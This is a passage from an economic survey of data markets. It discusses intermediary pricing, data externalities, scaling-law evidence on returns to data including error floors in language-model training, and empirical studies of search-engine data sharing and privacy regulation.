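Start-ups that pay for data do not necessarily solve the problem. Ichihashi gives the example of Killi, which in late 2020 paid users $1 a month for a personal profile and $3 if they added shopping and browsing data. Such a company might handle data more safely than an established broker but still fail to displace it if the firms that buy data value the broker's product more.

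### Exclusive contracts

The low price depends on a ban on exclusive contracts. Intermediaries in Ichihashi's model cannot pay the consumer on the condition that she sells to nobody else. If they could, data would in effect be rival again and she would receive 10. Jones and Tonetti also rule out exclusivity, but in their model this spreads data widely, whereas in Ichihashi's it takes away the consumer's bargaining power.

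The two results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish exclusive deals with intermediaries from exclusive deals with the firms that use the data. Jones and Tonetti's argument requires preventing a carmaker from buying sole use of its customers' records, but drivers could still appoint a single agent to sell those records to every carmaker. If intermediaries competed to be that agent, they would pass most of the revenue on to drivers. The law would still have to prevent the agent from signing an exclusive deal with one carmaker.

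Enforcement would be difficult because an intermediary would have to know whether a consumer had also sold data elsewhere. Ichihashi shows that if intermediaries cannot see whose data their rivals hold, more elaborate contracts may leave the consumer with the same low payment. He also considers giving consumers more bargaining power, for instance by having mobile phone carriers negotiate for their subscribers.

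Who gets the surplus is separate from whether the economy uses data efficiently. Ichihashi assumes that total surplus is greatest when the firm acquires all the data, and in the example the firm acquires all of it whether the consumer receives 4 or 10. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people choose how much data to sell, so a low price could also reduce the amount sold. This would happen if an intermediary with market power set one price per record and held it down by buying fewer records, but not if it could offer a fixed sum for a fixed amount of data.

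### Data that overlaps and data that fits together

Leakage does not always lower prices. Ichihashi (2021), in *The Economics of Data Externalities*, compares two extremes. Data is perfectly substitutable if the firm can learn everything it wants even when any one person's record is missing. It is perfectly complementary if losing any one record makes the rest useless. For example, a platform may want to know whether a buyer's taste matches a seller's product, and it may learn nothing from knowing only one of the two.

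Suppose a firm gains 20 from three people's data, and its use of the data either harms or benefits each person by 4. The table shows what happens when the firm collects all the data.

| Effect on each person | Type of data | Payment to each person | Consumers' total gain | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 4 | Substitutable | 0 | −12 | 20 |
| Loses 4 | Complementary | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Gains 4 | Substitutable | 0 | 12 | 20 |
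| Gains 4 | Complementary | −4 (a fee) | 0 | 32 |

When people's data is substitutable, no single person can change what the firm learns by refusing to sell. People therefore give up their data for nothing even when its use harms them, as user 2 nearly does when her data closely matches user 1's. They also won't pay a fee for a benefit they would get anyway. When the data is complementary, any one person can block the whole project by refusing, so the firm has to compensate each person for their loss, but it can also charge each of them for the full benefit.

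Ichihashi's paper affects how one should interpret a low price for data, though it does not cite Jones and Tonetti and is not a response to them. One more driver's records probably add little to those of a million others, so driving data looks substitutable. A price near zero leaves drivers with the benefit if the main result is safer cars, but with an uncompensated loss if insurers use the same records to raise premiums.

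A firm that can choose which information to request can pay everyone less by designing its requests so that other people's answers weaken each person's bargaining position. Ichihashi finds that such a firm would collect at least the efficient amount of information and would never leave consumers better off than if it had collected nothing.

### Leakage and wide use together

Jones and Tonetti do not model how one person's data can reveal information about others. Acemoglu and colleagues do, but they leave out the gains from many firms using the same data, since even their competing platforms hold separate groups of users. Ichihashi's *Competing Data Intermediaries* covers both, but in separate extensions. In one, consumers' data reveals information about other consumers, which can leave them worse off than if there were no intermediaries. In the other, several firms buy the data, and the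 payment to the consumer can stay as low as before. Those firms do not compete with each other, so the model does not include the fear of creative destruction.

A combined model would have to specify whether users' privacy losses grow with the number of firms that use their data, as a small change to the two-user example shows. Suppose the platform sells its predictions to three firms that do not compete, and each gains 1 per unit of leaked information. If the users' privacy losses stay the same, total surplus rises from −0.31 to about 2.2, and it becomes efficient for both users to sell. They still receive only 0.11 and 0.44, so they lose out unless some of the firms' gains reach them through better or cheaper products. But if every additional firm causes as much harm as the first, the losses triple along with the gains, and total surplus falls to −0.94.

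Jones and Tonetti's treatment of privacy is close to the favourable case, because people's discomfort in their model does not grow as the number of firms rises. They were also thinking of data that, as they noted in their 2020 slides, can be useful even if it is anonymous, such as driving records used to train a car to brake. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the platform's gain and the user's loss both come from predicting that user more accurately, which better describes targeted advertising or insurance. Another carmaker that trains its software on a driver's records may do her no further harm, but each additional insurer that learns of her illness could refuse to cover her.

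## Evidence on returns to data and on sharing between firms

Growth theorists disagree about whether returns to data have a ceiling, and researchers can test this by measuring how accuracy changes as they add data of one kind. If accuracy never stopped improving, that would favour Jones and Tonetti over Farboodi and Veldkamp. The case for wide sharing holds only if data from other products or firms is useful, and the case for consumer ownership holds only if firms keep useful data to themselves. If firms already sell it freely, Farboodi and Veldkamp's efficient data market is the better description.

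### More data of the same kind

Jones and Tonetti took their evidence from two studies of image recognition, a 2015 study from Facebook and a 2017 study from Google, whose researchers trained software on between 10 million and 300 million images. They assumed that the error rate is proportional to $M^{-\beta}$, where $M$ is the number of images, and obtained five estimates of $\beta$ between 0.033 and 0.143, with a mean of 0.082. At the mean, doubling the number of images cuts the error rate by about 5.5 percent. The 2019 paper gives 5.9 percent, which is the rise in the inverse of the error rate. Halving the error rate takes about 4,700 times as many images.

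The error rate in the Google study showed no sign of levelling off, and Jones and Tonetti took this as support for the shape of their production function. Whether it supports that shape depends on how accuracy is valued. Suppose software misreads 8 of every 100 medical scans. Each halving of the error rate doubles the number of scans per mistake, without limit, but the number of additional mistakes avoided per 100 scans falls from 4 to 2 to 1. A hospital that values each avoided mistake equally therefore has bounded returns to data, much as in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, even though the error rate follows a power law.

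Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that they cannot derive $\eta$, the weight on data in production, from $\beta$ without knowing how errors affect productivity, so they relied on a guess.

### Error floors in AI training

Returns would be bounded even on Jones and Tonetti's preferred reading if some errors remained however much data a firm had:

$$\text{error} = E + c\,M^{-\beta}$$

Here $E$ is the error floor and $c$ is a constant. The inverse of the error rate cannot exceed $1/E$. Jones and Tonetti fitted their curves without a floor.

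Researchers who train language models usually include a floor when they estimate how a model's loss falls with more data. The loss is lower the more probability the model gives to the words that come next, and it cannot fall to zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared three training methods and estimated data exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, with floors between 1.89 and 1.96. With an exponent of 0.235, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 19 times as much data.

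These exponents look much more favourable than 0.082, but part of the difference may come from the floor. The table shows a loss that starts at an arbitrary 3.9 and falls towards a floor of 1.9 with an exponent of 0.235. The last column shows a power law with no floor that matches this loss at the starting amount of data and at 100 times that amount.

| Data, relative to the start | Loss with a floor | Power law without a floor |
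|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 10 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| 100 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.98 | 1.13 |

The curve without a floor has an exponent of only 0.09. It understates the returns to data at first, then predicts impossible gains. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the floor can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two. Jones and Tonetti's low estimates may partly reflect this, although they used a different measure of error.

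Barkeshli and colleagues allowed for a floor on the loss and found data exponents of about 0.5 for small language models, so quadrupling the data halves the part of the loss above the floor. When they fitted curves to the effect of more data, exponential curves had 50 to 100 times the mean squared error of power laws. This supports the power law that Jones and Tonetti assumed, but with a floor added.

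Exponents also differ between fields. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.57 and a floor of 2.90 for a model trained on data from about 200 million biological cells. A single value of $\eta$ for the whole economy therefore leaves out a lot of variation.

Jones and Tonetti suggested that better algorithms might offset diminishing returns, and the evidence gives this some support. According to *Fast and Simplex* (2025), most new techniques shift the error without changing the exponent. The three methods in *Pre-training under infinite compute* also had nearly the same exponent, so switching to a better method has the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed factor, whatever the scale. A steady supply of such improvements could keep accuracy rising for a long time.

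They could not remove the randomness in the text, though. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the data exponent from the text alone, using how much easier it is to predict the next word with more context and how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance. The predictions agreed with the measured exponents, which suggests that the limits come largely from the data rather than the algorithm.

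*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the error floor into errors that extra context can remove and those it cannot. More data of the same kind removes neither. A hospital with a million scans might therefore gain more from its patients' genetic records than from another million scans, which would be a reason to combine data from different sources.

### Data from other products and other uses

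A study of Amazon by Patrick Bajari and his co-authors is less encouraging about combining data. It examined the company's weekly sales forecasts by product category. Jones and Tonetti report that forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on it, but hardly improved as the number of products in the category grew. Veldkamp and Chung add that the forecasts improved over time for other reasons too, probably better models and technology.

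The flat result matters because Jones and Tonetti's bundle of shared data grows in direct proportion to the number of firms. With the 100,000 or so firms in their example, their formula implies that sharing would raise output per person by about 50 percent even if other firms' data had only 1 percent of the weight instead of half. But if the bundle stops becoming more useful after the first few sources, as the Amazon forecasts suggest, most of this gain disappears.

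Amazon's products are an imperfect stand-in for firms. A retailer may learn little about demand for one toaster from sales of another, but Tesla and Waymo both need to know how pedestrians behave, so a rival's driving records are more like additional weeks of data on the same product. The Amazon study therefore casts more doubt on Jones and Tonetti's figures for a whole economy than on their argument about a single industry.

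The Center for Growth and Opportunity (CGO), a US research centre, published an essay that questions whether the argument holds even within an industry. It argues that data is often specific to the firm that collected it. Tesla, for example, may record its data in a form that makes Waymo's data useless to it. The essay cites interviews by Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg of New York University, who asked engineers and executives how they would use exported Facebook data to compete with Facebook. Nicholas and Weinberg concluded that the data was not enough to copy Facebook and too tailored to Facebook to be of much other use. The essay also cites the bankruptcy of the casino company Caesars Entertainment. Assessors valued its loyalty programme at nearly $1 billion, but according to an official report, another company would probably struggle to absorb it.

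The essay goes too far in claiming that the model breaks down if firms cannot learn from each other, because Jones and Tonetti's equation then gives the result for an economy without sharing. The examples do show that the usefulness of shared data should be measured case by case.

Facial recognition is a case where data does carry over to a new use. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied Chinese facial recognition firms that won contracts from public security agencies. Such contracts can give a firm access to surveillance video, which it needs to train its software. They classed a contract as data-rich if the agency's prefecture had an above-median number of high-resolution cameras. Over the next three years, firms that won data-rich contracts produced about two more commercial software products than firms that won data-scarce contracts.

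Comparing two groups of contract winners helps to separate the effect of data from other benefits of working for the government, such as political connections. The two groups also showed no difference in software production before the contracts. But Beraja and colleagues counted products without measuring their quality or value, and they did not try to separate the effect of the data from that of algorithms trained on it. The result shows that one firm can use the same data for two purposes, whereas Jones and Tonetti's main claim is about many firms using the same data at once.

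Evidence from satellite images comes closer to that claim. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, cite research by Abhishek Nagaraj on Landsat, a US government programme that makes its images public. Access to the images led to more gold discoveries, especially by new entrants. This fits both parts of Jones and Tonetti's argument, since the shared data was productive and helped new entrants compete with established firms.

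### Experiments with search engines

Search engines learn from which results people click on, and Google has far more click data than its rivals. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020, Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for 5,000 queries with 12 amounts of data, from 0.1 percent of its click records to all of them. Two research assistants and several hundred online workers then rated the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

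For popular queries, the quality of Cliqz's results levelled off near Google's once it used about 20 percent of its data. For rare queries, which made up 74 percent of the traffic, quality was much lower but still rising when Cliqz used all its data. More data can therefore do almost nothing for one part of a service while still improving the rest, and an average for the whole firm would not show this difference.

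Cliqz used browser software to record searches on any search engine, including Google, so it was already learning from people's use of its competitors. But the experiment did not add Google's own records, and Klein and colleagues say they cannot tell whether Cliqz would ever have matched Google on rare queries.

A larger rival seems to have less to gain. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used internal records from Microsoft's Bing to estimate how often users click on results for queries that Bing has not seen before. The click rate rose by the same small amount each time the number of searches Bing had handled doubled. They predict that access to Google's data would raise the rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, but call this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

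In their model, Bing has 11 percent of the US desktop market and Google has most of the rest. If data is roughly proportional to market share, access to Google's data would give Bing about nine times as much data and 5.5 percent more clicks. With Jones and Tonetti's $\eta$ of 0.06, nine times the data would raise output by 14 percent. Clicks are only a rough measure of output, but the comparison suggests that 0.06 may be too high for a search engine that already has a lot of data.

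Lei and colleagues tested how losing a competitor's help affects a firm. They worked with a Chinese technology company whose app completed users' search queries partly with suggestions from the country's leading search engine. For 108 days, the company withheld those suggestions from a randomly chosen group among more than 2.3 million users. Clicks on suggested queries fell by 4.6 percent on average. The researchers estimated that a fall of that size would reduce clicks on the top search result by a little under 1 percent.

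The loss was between 8.1 and 9 percent in the first three weeks but only 3.6 to 4.5 percent in the last few. Lei and colleagues attribute the recovery to the company's own data, which accumulated faster without the leader's suggestions. Relying on another firm's data can thus slow a firm's own learning. Jones and Tonetti's model cannot produce this effect because all its data expires at the end of each period. The experiment measured the value of finished suggestions, which reflect the leader's algorithm as well as its data.

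### Whether firms hold useful data back

The search experiments show that a smaller firm can benefit from a larger one's data, but not why the larger firm might keep it to itself. Klein and colleagues assume that a dominant search engine has no incentive to share. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, enforced since March 2024, gives rival search engines the right to request data on users' queries from the largest ones. The law suggests that legislators thought firms shared too little voluntarily, but firms may have withheld data because of privacy concerns or the cost of preparing it, rather than fear of competition.

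Firms also share the benefits of data without handing it over. The leading Chinese search engine let a smaller company use its suggestions, and Google and Bing have offered similar services. Veldkamp and Chung call this an indirect sale, and give the example of a firm that uses its data to place another company's advertisements. Counting only sales of raw data would therefore overstate how much data firms hoard.

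Wide data sharing has long existed in lending. Jones and Tonetti mention credit bureaus, which collect borrowers' records and supply them to many lenders. Lei and colleagues cite a study of employment records supplied by Equifax, a credit bureau. The study found that access to the records benefited both car-loan borrowers and lenders.

A direct test of Jones and Tonetti's explanation would compare how much data firms sell to competitors and to other buyers, or measure whether selling data makes a firm more likely to lose its market. Allcott and colleagues come closest to the second test, using a simulation. They recruited 2,354 US internet users and paid some of them to switch search engines. They also reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the Google users who were offered $10 to try Bing. The estimated effect was a 3.4 percentage point drop in Bing's market share, which was too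 imprecise to distinguish from zero. Because users responded so weakly to quality, the simulation predicts that giving Google's data to Bing would barely change market shares.

If that is right, Google would risk little by selling its data, and the fear that leads firms to hoard data in Jones and Tonetti's model would be weak in this market. The public would also lose little from Google's refusal to share. Klein and colleagues are more optimistic about sharing because they expect that better access to data would encourage rivals to innovate and Google to respond. The simulation does not include this extra investment.

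### When rivals hold the same data

Klein and colleagues argue that compulsory sharing would not directly harm a dominant search engine, because data is nonrival and the firm would lose only its exclusive access. But exclusive access can be very valuable. Veldkamp and Chung point out that although many firms can use the same data, its value depends on how intensively others use it. Google's search results would be just as good after sharing, but its profits could fall if Bing's results improved.

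Jones and Tonetti's creative-destruction term partly meets this objection. It adds

$$\delta(\tilde{x}) = \frac{\delta_0}{2}\tilde{x}^2$$

to the yearly rate at which a firm loses its business, where $\tilde{x}$ is the fraction of its data that it sells and $\delta_0$ measures the threat from competitors. Selling half the data creates a quarter of the risk of selling all of it. Nonrival data can therefore be costly to share in their model.

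The term covers only the seller's loss from sudden displacement. A real firm might instead have to cut its prices a little each year. The model also leaves out any loss to buyers when their competitors acquire the same data. This makes sense for software that prevents crashes, because a car is no less safe when other cars are safe too, but less sense for data that shops use to take customers from each other. Sharing that data widely could eliminate the private gain without creating much public benefit.

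### Privacy rules and consumer control

Evidence suggests that the effect of privacy rules depends on what kind of data they restrict. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker studied search engines that shortened the time they kept individual users' data, in some cases to 90 days, and found little effect on the quality of results, as one would expect if old data quickly loses its value. In an experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which Lei and colleagues cite, engagement and purchases fell significantly when the company stopped using personal data to recommend products.

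Both restrictions concern a firm's use of data on its own users, whereas Jones and Tonetti modelled a ban on data sales. A field experiment on Meta's advertising is closer to that ban. Lei and colleagues report that advertisers paid more to acquire each customer when they lost data on what people did outside Meta's platforms. Data from other firms was evidently useful to these advertisers, though some of their gain from it may have come at other sellers' expense.

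Lei and colleagues also cite a study of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It found that consumers put more effort into searching for information and products after the law took effect. Jones and Tonetti's model does not include this burden on consumers.

Jones and Tonetti cite Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker's finding that genetic testing spread more when privacy rules gave patients control over whether others could pass on their results. Jones and Tonetti call this consistent with their mechanism, and it suggests that consumer control can increase the supply of data. But the patients were deciding whether to create the data by taking a test, rather than how much of it to sell.
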